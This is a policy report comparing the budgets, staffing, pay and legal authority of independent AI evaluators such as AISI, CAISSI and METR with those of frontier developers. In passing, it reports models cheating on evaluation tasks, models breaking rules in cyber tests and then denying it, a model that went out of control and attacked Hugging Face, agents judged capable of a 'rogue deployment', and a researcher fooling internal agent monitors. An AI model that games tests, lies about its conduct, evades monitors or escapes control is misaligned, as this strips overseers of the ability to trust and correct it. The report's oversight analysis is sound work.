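# Staffing, compute and expertise gaps between independent AI evaluators and frontier developers

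## Who evaluates frontier AI and what powers they have

In an independent evaluation, people who do not work for the company that built an AI model test what it can do and how it behaves. The few companies that train the most capable models, known as frontier developers, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They all test their own models. Since 2023, a small group of government bodies and nonprofits has also tested many of these models, mostly for abilities that could cause large-scale harm: helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons and, in AI agents (models that carry out long computer tasks on their own), escaping their developers' control.

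Nearly all of this testing depends on the developer's consent. The developer chooses which version the testers see and when, and often has a say in what they may publish.

### One evaluation from start to finish

METR, a US nonprofit that assesses whether developers could lose control of their agents, kept a dated log of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI released in November 2025. The log is a good guide to the usual stages of an evaluation: agreement, access, test building, runs, analysis and findings.

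The agreement was a standard non-disclosure contract that required OpenAI's communications and legal teams to review and approve METR's report. METR takes no payment for evaluations, though it accepts free access and free tokens, the units of text by which developers measure and bill model use. According to METR's (2026) outline of its confidentiality rules, only the METR researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename.

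OpenAI gave METR access in stages. On 4 November METR received an early checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training that may differ from the one released to the public. The next day it got a connection that showed the model's reasoning traces, the working text a model writes before it answers. It also sent OpenAI a checklist of questions that no outside test could settle, such as whether training had pushed the model to hide its reasoning. METR received a second checkpoint on 7 November and the most important answers on 10 November. It learned on 11 November that the second checkpoint was the final one, and on 12 November that a bug might have affected it, so the tests should ideally be rerun. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November. The testing window, from an evaluator's first access to the date its findings are due, was therefore about ten days, and METR learned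 of the possible bug with two days left.

METR could work at that speed because it had built its tests long before. There are 170 tasks, mainly in software and AI research, and METR had paid people to do most of them and timed their work. An agent attempts every task, and METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve to the agent's success rate against the time each task takes a human. The agent's "50% time horizon" is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

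METR capped the text the model could process or produce at 32 million tokens per attempt. This token budget was the highest METR had ever used, though the model gained little beyond 5 million tokens. METR also tested the model in OpenAI's own Codex software to see whether it would do better there, but it did worse. Evaluators call this work elicitation, which means using prompts, tools, fine-tuning and repeated attempts to draw out the most a model can do, and doing it poorly makes a model look safer than it is.

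The analysis took human judgement as well as computing. An automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs for possible cheating, such as exploiting a flaw in the test. Staff read those 27 and decided that the model had cheated in 14. Counting the 14 as failures cut the estimated horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes. The headline figure was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Staff also checked 81 transcripts for signs that the model was underperforming on purpose and found none.

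METR published its findings on 19 November. Besides reporting the measurement, it projected OpenAI's progress six months ahead and concluded that further development on the existing trend carried a low risk of agents automating AI research or surviving on their own outside human control. That conclusion relied on OpenAI's answers to the checklist, which METR assumed to be true without verifying them. METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that the company's review would cover only confidential material, and METR changed none of its conclusions. OpenAI still had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the exercise as formal oversight.

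The same procedure can fail to give a usable number. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had run on the same software. METR estimated a time horizon of about 11 hours when it counted the cheating attempts as failures, more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes, and 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, when it excluded them. METR called none of these figures robust. It still judged that the model could not fully automate AI research, but based this on the general trend in AI capabilities and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

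An evaluator can avoid this dependence by waiting until a model is released, but by then the public already has it. METR tested models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen after release, with no company involvement.

### The main bodies

The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. AISI is a taxpayer-funded research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests leading models before and after release, in areas including cyber misuse, the strength of safeguards, and models' ability to copy themselves or evade control.

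Its US counterpart has had three names. The Biden administration created it in the Commerce Department as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would be renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which Carvao (2025) read as a change of emphasis from safety to secure innovation. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and is federally funded, with an annual budget about one-eighth of AISI's. NIST's official page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists the centre's priorities as cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and the study of foreign models.

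The European Commission set up the EU AI Office in 2024 to supervise general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act. The office is mainly a regulator, though it also tests models. The EU budget funds it, and it buys some of its expertise from outside, including advice from METR on how to assess loss of control.

METR began as ARC Evals, a team Beth Barnes led inside the Alignment Research Center, and became a separate nonprofit in December 2023. Donors, including AISI, pay for most of its work. METR accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers, but it makes heavy use of free tokens from the companies.

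Marius Hobbhahn and colleagues founded Apollo Research in London in 2023 with philanthropic grants. It specialises in studying scheming, in which a model pursues its own goal and hides this from the people in charge of it. It has tested unreleased models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

SecureBio is a US nonprofit that the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt co-founded to reduce the risk of engineered pandemics. Its AI team writes and runs tests of whether a model can give expert help with laboratory work on viruses. SecureBio, too, relies mainly on philanthropy.

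### Four strengths of authority

A body that can only advise gives its findings to a developer or a minister, who may ignore them. A body that can publish its findings without the developer's permission can embarrass the developer but cannot stop it. A body with the power to delay can hold up a decision for a fixed period or until testing ends, and one with a veto can forbid the decision. The powers to delay and veto are binding only where the law backs them, and in late 2026 much of what looks like a power to delay has no legal backing.

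AISI can publish its findings. In July 2026 it reported that five frontier models had all broken the rules in its cybersecurity tests, and that most denied it when questioned (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Its access to unreleased models is less secure. Two months later, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US systems were safe (Reuters, 2026, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*).

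CAISSI's role has shrunk to advising the government of the day in private. After the Chinese model GLM-5.2 was released in June 2026, CAISSI completed an assessment of it, which NIST announced on the centre's page. By November the centre had stopped publishing its research, and its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). An earlier Reuters report, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), described a plan to transfer three of the centre's senior staff.

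The US government does delay releases, but CAISSI does not make the decision. Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, asks developers to voluntarily give the government certain models for up to 30 days before the first outside partners get them. The director of the National Security Agency sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this arrangement because nobody outside can catch an error. In practice, the administration has been firmer than the order's text. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that OpenAI restricted a new model on 26 June at the administration's request, and that hours later Anthropic announced that the administration had approved a limited release of its own strongest cybersecurity model. In July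 two people told CNBC that officials were now choosing which companies could have the newest models, while a White House official said that the White House does not approve releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the administration finished a testing framework in August but had still not released it a month later. Without a published framework, developers who want to contest a delay and citizens who think a release came too soon have no public rule to cite.

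METR's freedom to publish varies by contract. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies had no right to approve the public report, though each could redact its own non-public information or withdraw silently before approving its use. Three months later, when METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI again had the right of approval.

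| Body | Strongest authority, late 2026 | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Publish | Sees unreleased models only by cooperation |
| CAISSI | Advise | Has stopped publishing; others in government decide on delay |
| EU AI Office | Veto, through the Commission's power to have a model restricted or withdrawn | Covers the EU market |
| METR | Publish | Some contracts give the developer a right of approval |
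| Apollo Research | Publish on released models, advise on unreleased ones | Early access depends on the developer |
| SecureBio | Publish on released models, advise on unreleased ones | Early access depends on the developer |

More evaluators are coming, but they will have no more authority than the existing ones. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Three stronger proposals in Congress would let the government block a dangerous model, but none had passed by early December, when *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared them.

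### Approving autonomy

Most of these arrangements depend on the release of a model, but some of the most important decisions involve no release. An autonomy approval, for example, is a decision to let an AI system act with less human checking than before, whether inside a company or in public use.

An engineer at a frontier developer might read each change a coding agent makes to the company's software before merging it into the main codebase. If the agent has a good record and the engineers are busy, a manager might decide to let its changes merge as soon as they pass automated tests. The model has not changed and customers notice nothing, so an oversight regime triggered only by new releases would not examine this decision. Yet a mistake or deliberate sabotage by the agent can now reach the company's systems without human review. If those systems include the ones that train or monitor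 the next model, the problem can spread to that model too.

Evaluators' findings already depend partly on developers' internal decisions. METR's low-risk finding in November 2025 rested in part on an assurance that OpenAI did not let GPT-5.1-Codex-Max perform security-critical functions without some human oversight. OpenAI could have changed that rule the following week, which would have removed part of the basis for the finding. METR's early 2026 assessment of internal use at the four companies concluded that their agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents could not have made such a deployment hard to shut down, but METR expected that reassurance to weaken substantially within months.

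The SAFE AI Act, one of the three proposals in Congress, would cover such decisions. Hashim and colleagues report that it would let the Commerce Department's testing centre require companies to keep specified levels of meaningful human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Most of the Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

A power like that raises the standard an evaluator has to meet. An adviser can afford to be wrong, because someone else weighs the advice and makes the decision. A body with the last word has no such cover: a mistaken yes removes a human check that was needed, and a mistaken no can cost a company months of work on a system that was safe. What would a body need before its yes or no deserved to be final? It would need six resources:

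- money, from a source that the developer under test does not control;
- people who understand frontier models well enough to find what the developer's own staff missed;
- compute, meaning the chips or token budgets to run tests at the scale on which the model will really work;
- access to the right checkpoint, its reasoning traces and the company's records of how it uses the model internally;
- time to run the tests, and to run them again when something breaks;
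- freedom to report the result, whether or not the company or the government likes it.

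## Comparing budgets and headcounts

Money comes first among the six resources because it pays for most of the others. AISI and CAISI do much the same kind of testing, but AISI gets about nine times as much public money a year. Both have far smaller budgets than a frontier developer. According to press reports, OpenAI spent about $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2025, or roughly $37 million a day. At that rate, it spent as much as AISI's current annual budget every two and a half days.

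| Body | Annual budget | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | £66 million, about $89 million (June 2026) | More than 100 technical staff, plus policy, strategy and operations teams (June 2026) |
| CAISSI | $10 million from Congress, or about $15 million with a loan (fiscal 2026) | Perhaps 20 to 35 posts, estimated from the budget |
| EU AI Office | Part of the European Commission's budget | More than 125 across the whole office, including the safety unit (2025) |
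| METR | No annual total on its website | 27 technical and 6 operations staff, besides leadership and policy staff (November 2026) |
| OpenAI | About $6.7 billion on research and development in six months (first half of 2025) | Thousands |

The AI Security Institute publishes its own figures, and the METR numbers are a count of the names on its staff page. Anthropic and Google DeepMind each employ thousands of people. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, does not report the lab's spending separately.

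Nonprofits' accounts are a better guide to their budgets and headcounts than their websites. A US charity's annual tax return, Form 990, lists its total expenses and number of employees, but is usually a year or more out of date. A legislator can ask Apollo Research, which started in London, for the same two numbers.

### Comparing like with like

Comparing an independent evaluator's budget with OpenAI's whole research budget overstates the gap. Much of OpenAI's budget goes to chips for training new models, and an evaluator can test a frontier model without training one. OpenAI's own safety and evaluation teams are a closer comparison.

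Those teams can be small. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said in August 2024 that about 16 people at OpenAI were working on the long-term safety of very capable AI, down from about 30. AISI now has several times as many technical staff. But Kokotajlo's figure is more than two years old, and it leaves out staff who tested for cyber and biological misuse or built safeguards against it.

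Comparing the size of an independent evaluator's team with that of a developer's testing team understates the gap. A developer's testers work only on their own company's models and can ask the engineers who trained those models for help, while an independent evaluator divides its staff among several companies. METR's early 2026 assessment covered four developers, so even if its 27 technical staff had worked on nothing else, there would have been fewer than seven people per developer.

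Total headcounts are a poor measure of how much work either side puts into testing a particular developer's models, so it helps to compare figures for that work alone. The developer can report how many full-time staff test its models for dangerous capabilities and for attempts to evade control, and what that work costs in a year, including computing. The evaluator can report how many of its staff work on that developer's models.

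A few other differences distort the comparison:

- AISI counts only technical staff in its "100+". The EU AI Office's 125 include lawyers, economists and policy specialists, and its safety unit is just one of several units.
- AISI says it can mobilise more than £15 million in grants to outside researchers. If that money comes out of the £66 million, the sum left for its own staff and tests is nearer £50 million.
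- Computing power and free tokens from developers mostly sit outside the published budgets, so METR and AISI can run more tests than their cash alone would allow.

### Who pays METR

METR's first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at the conference organisation TED. Since then its supporters have included Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and pooled funds such as Longview Philanthropy's. The EU AI Office also pays METR for technical advice, which provides a small part of its income.

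METR's refusal of company money also covers gifts that employees of frontier developers make or direct others to make. Some of those employees are rich and care a great deal about AI risk, so METR gives up a large pool of likely donors. The policy means no developer can punish a harsh finding by cutting METR's income, although a developer can still cut off access or free tokens.

A long donor list protects METR against the loss of any one donor. But donors can change their priorities at the same time, and none has a legal duty to keep an evaluator running. AISI is one of those donors, so a legislator who hears the same conclusion from both bodies should not treat them as fully independent sources.

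### Ten or fifteen million dollars for the US centre

Sources give two figures for CAISSI's budget, and both are right. ABC News reported in November 2026 that the centre receives $10 million a year. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, put its funding at about $15 million in a costing from spring 2026.

Congress provided the $10 million for fiscal 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026). The extra money comes from a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government computing. The loan covered fiscal 2025 and 2026, so IFP added half of it to one year's budget. The loan was mainly for building evaluation tools and testing models so that federal agencies could adopt AI safely. That purpose is narrower than the centre's present mission, but IFP counted the loan because the work overlaps.

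For fiscal 2026, $15 million is the better measure of what the centre could spend. Since the loan period ended on 30 September 2026, the better measure has been $10 million. ABC News put the $10 million at about one-eighth of AISI's budget, but at October 2026 exchange rates it is closer to one-ninth.

The $10 million is a maximum, so NIST could spend less on the centre. The congressional wording that Federal Budget IQ quotes gives NIST "no less than" $55 million for AI research and measurement, and "up to" $10 million for the centre. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, the centre had received the same $10 million in each of the two previous years. The models it tests became far more capable over that time.

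### What $84 million would buy

IFP estimated the staff the centre would need for each job that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gives it. It compared these estimates with staffing at AISI and other evaluators, and costed two versions.

A "limited" centre would cost $26 million a year. It would run basic tests of new American and foreign models for the most serious risks, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and hidden backdoors, and would write baseline standards. It would have little capacity to work with industry or other countries. An "equipped" centre would cost $84 million and could do everything in the plan. The administration's request for fiscal 2027 is $27 million, almost exactly the cost of the limited centre. IFP points out that officials drew up that request before Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI released GPT-5.5, two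 models with much stronger hacking abilities than their predecessors.

IFP's main assumption is that one post costs about $350,000 a year. That is a salary of $195,200, near the top of the ordinary federal pay scale, multiplied by 1.8 to cover benefits and NIST's internal running costs. Dividing $84 million by $350,000 gives 240 posts.

That number is too high, because some of the $84 million goes on other things. IFP adds 10% to staff costs for overhead. It then adds 10% of the new total for contracts and grants, and 8% of the same total for compute. If staff costs are S, the whole budget is:

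S × 1.10 × (1 + 0.10 + 0.08) = 1.298 × S

For a budget of $84 million, S is about $64.7 million, which pays for about 185 posts. The rest is roughly $6.5 million for overhead, $7.1 million for contracts and grants, and $5.7 million for compute.

IFP's breakdown by task gives a slightly lower estimate. It assigns $3.5 million to bringing expertise into government, $24.6 million to developing tests and standards, $13.7 million to monitoring AI and running the tests, and $10.2 million to sharing findings and working with industry and other countries. If the full $52 million is staff cost, it pays for about 149 people. IFP allows one support post for every six to ten technical posts, which brings the total to between 164 and 174. An equipped centre would therefore have between 165 and 185 staff, well short of 240.

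The same method turns the other sums under discussion into people:

| Annual funding | Where the figure comes from | Posts if staff took all of it | Posts after overhead, contracts and compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Congress, fiscal 2026 | 29 | 22 |
| $15 million | The same, plus half the loan | 43 | 33 |
| $20 million | House bill H.R. 9363 | 57 | 44 |
| $26 million | IFP's limited centre | 74 | 57 |
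| $27 million | Administration's request, fiscal 2027 | 77 | 59 |
| $84 million | IFP's equipped centre | 240 | 185 |
| $100 million | Rep. Jay Obernolte's estimate | 286 | 220 |

The administration's plans suggest that these ratios are about right. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for a budget hearing, breaks down the 2027 request, which would add $16.053 million to the centre's budget and pay for 34 new posts. IFP's ratios would give 35. The match is imperfect evidence because the 34 posts are for AI work across a wider NIST programme, and some might go elsewhere in the agency.

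Legislators have some reason to be cautious about IFP's $84 million figure, because IFP wants the centre to have more money. It signed an April 2026 letter asking Congress for an increase, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026). Still, the figure looks plausible beside AISI's budget of about $89 million. IFP also calculates that the US would spend $850 million a year if it gave AI evaluation the same share of government spending as Britain does. That calculation is a fair way to compare how much priority the two governments give evaluation, but it is a poor guide to how much money the US needs, because testing a given model costs about the same whichever government does it.

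Two of IFP's assumptions probably make the estimate too low. The first is that a set of tests, once built, will run for many years without major updates, so the staff who built it can move to other work. But by June 2026 METR's task suite could not produce a robust time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because the model cheated so often. If tests stop being useful that quickly, the centre will have to keep paying people to build new ones. The second assumption is that compute will add only 8% to the cost of staff and overhead.

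IFP also costed a different job from that of a body with binding authority. Under the Action Plan, the centre would inform policy, write standards and watch foreign competitors, but it would not rule on autonomy approvals. An agency with that duty could drop some of the standards and international work, but it would need people to inspect how developers use their models internally, and IFP's costing does not include those inspectors.

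### The funding decisions of 2026

On 24 October 2026, HM Treasury announced an additional £120 million for AISI ($161 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*) to pay for research, tests of new AI systems and technical standards (*Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

The Treasury did not state how many years AISI's new £120 million covers, although the same announcement describes £10 million for research on AI and jobs as "per year". If AISI keeps its existing £66 million a year, the new money would bring its annual budget to £186 million if it all arrives in one year, £106 million if it is spread evenly over three years, or £96 million over four. Adding the full £120 million to AISI's annual budget is therefore unjustified until the government publishes a schedule.

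As part of the same package, OpenAI and Anthropic will give a new AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The lab will look for biological threats. The credits are worth up to three times AISI's annual budget, though they probably cost the companies much less than their face value. They do not go to AISI, but the British government now relies on two of the companies it tests for a large contribution to another part of its AI security work.

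There is wide agreement in Washington that CAISSI needs more money. The leading proposal is California Republican Jay Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363), which would write the centre into law. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The administration has requested more than $20 million for 2027.

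Obernolte himself thinks $20 million is too little. When the House Science Committee debated the bill in June, he offered an amendment to raise the figure to $100 million. He withdrew it because, he said, nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the amendment. The committee left the amount unchanged and sent the bill to the full House by 29 votes to 0.

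At a hearing on 22 July, Obernolte said the true need was "closer to $100 million a year". OpenAI had disclosed that week that one of its models had gone out of control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools, and Obernolte cited the attack as a reason for urgency. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed that the centre could use more resources but did not endorse a figure. ABC News reported that OpenAI had also asked policymakers to give the centre more money.

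If H.R. 9363 passes, it will set how much Congress may later give the centre, but the money itself must come from a separate appropriations bill. The House Appropriations Committee's version for fiscal 2027, *H.R. 8845* (2026), dated 15 May, would cut NIST's research funding by $119 million to $725 million, according to a summary by the committee's Democrats. Under that bill, any increase for the centre would have to come out of a smaller total.

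The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released five of its own bills on 12 November. A week later, Irene Ngun reported in Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* that the House and Senate were still negotiating and that the government's temporary funding law would expire on 11 December. Such laws generally hold agencies at the previous year's level, which is $10 million for the centre. Fiscal 2027 had begun on 1 October, so the centre had already gone two months without the increase the administration had requested.

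The administration has ways to find money without Congress. IFP suggests drawing on a Commerce Department fund for one-off expenses or moving funds within NIST, where it estimates that managers have discretion over about 70% of the main research account. A large transfer within NIST is hard to reconcile with the "up to $10 million" wording, though. Other agencies could also pay the centre to run evaluations for them, but IFP does not think these payments, together with staff on loan, could support even a limited centre.

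IFP also supports the EPIC Act, a bill that would create a nonprofit NIST Foundation to raise money from industry and philanthropists for work such as talent programmes and joint projects. Congress would still fund CAISI's core work, but the foundation could leave the centre partly dependent on companies whose models it tests, as charging those companies fees might. Congress could reduce that risk by copying METR's rule and barring gifts from frontier developers and their employees.

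## Recruiting and keeping qualified staff

The $195,200 salary in IFP's costing is the most that the ordinary federal pay scale allows in Washington. METR's lowest advertised salary for a researcher is about $90,000 higher. More money from Congress will therefore make the centre a stronger evaluator only if it can pay above that scale or offer recruits something they would not get at a developer.

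### What senior technical staff earn

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) compares base pay for senior technical staff at the EU AI Office, AISI and the European offices of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. The table adds IFP's federal figure and more recent salaries from AISI's and METR's job adverts. It leaves out shares, which only the developers offer.

| Employer | Base pay |
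|---|---|
| EU AI Office, Brussels | $52,000 to $109,000 |
| AISI, London | $126,000 to $175,000; up to about $195,000 in a September 2026 advert |
| CAISSI, Washington | Up to $195,200 on the ordinary federal scale (2025 rate) |
| METR, Berkeley | $285,548 to $503,116 for all levels of research staff (June 2026) |
| Developers' European offices | $241,000 to $422,000, with some posts above $724,000 |

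The fairest comparison is between AISI and the developers' European offices, because many of those offices are also in London. Even AISI's highest advertised salary is well below the bottom of the developers' range. The developers' figures are approximate because they come from pay that employees reported on Glassdoor and Levels.fyi. The government figures come mostly from official pay scales.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) already pays far more than the normal civil service rate. Its advert for the *Misuse Red Team*, which attacks models' safeguards to find their weaknesses, lists five pay levels from £65,000 to £145,000. The top level combines £74,605 in ordinary salary with a £70,395 "technical allowance". AISI also pays 28.97% of the ordinary salary into a pension, or about £21,600 at that level.

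METR has raised its pay quickly. In 2024 it offered research engineers between $180,000 and $420,000. In March 2026 it advertised a *Member of Technical Staff, Research* role at $250,000 to $450,000, and by June METR (2026) was offering the salaries in the table, with more for exceptional researchers. Gardhouse and colleagues' range for METR, $200,000 to $340,000, is therefore out of date. METR now describes its base salaries on its *Careers* page as competitive with those of the top AI companies.

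The pay gap extends to lawyers and policy staff, whom a body with binding authority would need to write its decisions and defend them in court. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, AISI pays its legal staff $58,000 to $101,000, while developers' European offices pay legal and policy staff about $199,000 to $290,000.

### Shares widen the gap

Base pay is the smaller part of what a developer's employee earns. Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on its staff in the third quarter of 2026, or about $107,000 per person per month (Kabir, 2026, *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*). Share awards made up $1.1 billion of that, and the company had 5,300 employees (杨, 2026, *Anthropic 人力成本曝光*). At that rate, the average employee costs Anthropic about $450,000 a year in salary, bonuses, benefits and payroll taxes, plus $830,000 in shares.

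METR's salaries are close to the first of those figures, though the averages include Anthropic's sales and office staff as well as its researchers. METR has no shares to offer, so a researcher who chooses it over Anthropic gives up most of the pay package.

The sums are much larger for people who joined Anthropic early. *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (EconoTimes, 2026) multiplies the roughly 2.8 billion shares tied to staff options and stock awards by the $83 price at which the company went public. That comes to about $43.9 million per employee. This figure doesn't subtract what staff must pay to exercise their options, and early employees pull the average up. *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million* (Fore, 2026) reports that at least 400 early hires will have $100 million or more. The $830,000 a year is a better guide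 for someone considering a job at Anthropic today.

No public pay scale can match this. But such wealth could also help evaluators, because a researcher who has already sold some shares can afford to work for AISI. The evaluator then has to ask whether the researcher still owns any shares.

### Four kinds of expertise

An evaluator needs four kinds of expertise, but it does not need to match a developer in every skill. The developers' lead is much larger in some of the four than in others.

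Developers are far ahead in machine learning engineering, the ability to train, modify and run large models, because only they train frontier models. Evaluators need less of this ability, but they must be able to fine-tune a model and run many tests at once. In its adverts for a cloud engineer, METR asks for at least eight years' experience and describes systems that run many thousands of separate test environments at the same time. Evaluators also save effort by sharing software. METR built its testing platform, Hawk, on Inspect, a free tool from the British government, and has released Hawk for others to use. IFP wants the US centre to assign few staff to tests of general ability, because industry already does these well.

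Evaluators and developers are more evenly matched in elicitation skill. A developer's testers have more time with each new model and know how the company trained it. Evaluators see models from several companies, and some of their staff work only on attacking safeguards. AISI's Misuse Red Team has published new automated attacks and worked with developers to fix the weaknesses it found. A developer's own tools do not always get the best performance from its model, as METR found with OpenAI's coding software. AISI is probably at least as good as developers at attacking safeguards, but developers are probably still better at getting the best performance from a model that is only days old.

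Domain knowledge means expertise in a field where a model could do harm, such as biology, cybersecurity or nuclear weapons. Governments know more than developers about the most dangerous parts of these fields because they hold classified information. A developer can hire a virologist, but it cannot see secret files on weapons programmes unless a government lets it. The testing body itself often lacks this knowledge, though. IFP expects the US centre to build its tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks with other agencies, such as the Department of Energy.

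Secrecy also shrinks the pool of recruits. In October 2025, the AI Security Institute (AISI) advertised for a *Research Scientist* in chemical and biological research. The post required a high level of security clearance that is largely restricted to UK nationals. AISI was still accepting applications in this area until September 2026, for the post of *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*. In cybersecurity the government's advantage is smaller, because private companies employ many of the best specialists.

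Knowledge of a developer's internal systems is the hardest kind of expertise for outside evaluators to acquire, and the developer inherently has more of it. It includes which tools the developer's AI agents can use, what the monitoring software records and who reads the alerts. Decisions about whether to let an agent act autonomously depend on this knowledge more than on any other, because the risk of removing a human check depends on what other checks remain.

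A METR researcher working inside Anthropic produced two findings that a test of the model alone could not have. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the researcher spent weeks there, with access to internal systems, testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour. Acting in place of an AI model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR also concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same, because the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming.

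Anthropic seems willing to host embedded evaluators again. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's share prospectus as a commitment to accept them whatever its competitors do. But what an evaluator learns at one company may not apply at another, and it goes out of date as soon as the host company changes its monitoring.

### Who has left, and where people go

The US centre has had trouble keeping a leader. ABC News reports that its director was hired in April 2026 and fired within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. Other staff have left, although ABC News does not give a number. In a centre with perhaps 20 to 35 posts, a few departures can remove most of its expertise in one subject. Good candidates also have reason to hesitate to join when they don't know who will lead the centre or what it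 will be allowed to do.

AISI lost a senior leader in a more orderly way. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, stepped back from full-time work at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She became vice-chair and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. She had also been the prime minister's adviser on AI, so the government had to fill two roles at once.

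People move between evaluators and developers in both directions. AISI's technical staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before she started the team that became METR, and Paul Christiano, who had led a safety team at OpenAI, became the US centre's head of AI safety in 2024. Elizabeth Kelly, the centre's first director, left in early 2025 and later joined Anthropic.

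A recruit from a developer brings some of the internal knowledge that evaluators find hardest to get, although confidentiality agreements limit what the recruit can share. Someone who leaves an evaluator for a developer knows how the evaluator designs its tests, and may have confidential information about the new employer's competitors. These cases are too few to show how often people move. A legislator can ask each evaluator how long its technical staff stay and where they go next.

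### Do mission and access make up for lower pay?

Evaluators often argue that people will accept less money for important work and early access to new models. AISI makes this case in its job adverts, promising access to several frontier models before release, plenty of computing power, direct contact with the prime minister's office, and freedom to publish and to do research without commercial pressure.

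METR's recent hiring supports only part of this argument, because it shows that good people will give up shares but not that they will accept a civil service salary. In the first half of 2026, METR hired researchers from top PhD programmes, an experienced chief operating officer and the founder of another nonprofit, and gave permanent jobs to some of its best contractors. But it also raised salaries by more than 10% over the same period, and it attributes its success to donors' generosity as well as candidates' interest.

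AISI is a better test because its pay is low by industry standards. It has still built a technical staff of more than 100, including people who could earn far more at the companies they came from. This suggests that mission and access make up for a large pay cut for some researchers. It is unclear how many, because AISI does not say in its adverts how many of its staff came from developers or how senior they were. These hires also do not show that AISI can keep people once a developer makes them an offer.

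Access to new models and the chance to publish help attract staff, but an evaluator can lose both. If developers withhold new models from AISI, as the White House has reportedly asked, AISI can't test them and loses one of its best arguments to applicants. CAISI has stopped publishing, so it is hard to recommend to scientists who want to inform the public.

Slow hiring also puts people off. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the EU AI Office had some early success recruiting, but that slow procedures and pressure to balance nationalities then made it hard to fill posts, including leadership roles. Applicants to AISI can face six assessment stages before security checks. METR has an advantage in hiring foreign researchers because, as a nonprofit, it can usually sponsor US work visas that are exempt from the annual limit.

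Even METR did not yet run its evaluations with the scale, reliability and speed needed to give them a formal role in regulation, according to its August 2026 job advert, *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*. It was hiring partly to change that.

### Ways to close the gap

Special pay scales are the most direct remedy, and AISI's technical allowance shows that a government can create them without changing pay across the civil service. IFP says that the US centre will need to pay its senior researchers and team leaders above the ordinary ceiling. It names two existing legal routes, though both have limits: NIST's special grades for senior scientists and the "excepted service", which sits outside the normal hiring rules.

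Paying 20 senior people $400,000 each, about the middle of METR's range, would cost $4.1 million a year more than paying them $195,200. That is 41% of the centre's present $10 million budget, but only 5% of the $84 million that IFP recommends. Colleagues on ordinary pay may resent special pay scales, which still cannot compete with the shares that developers offer.

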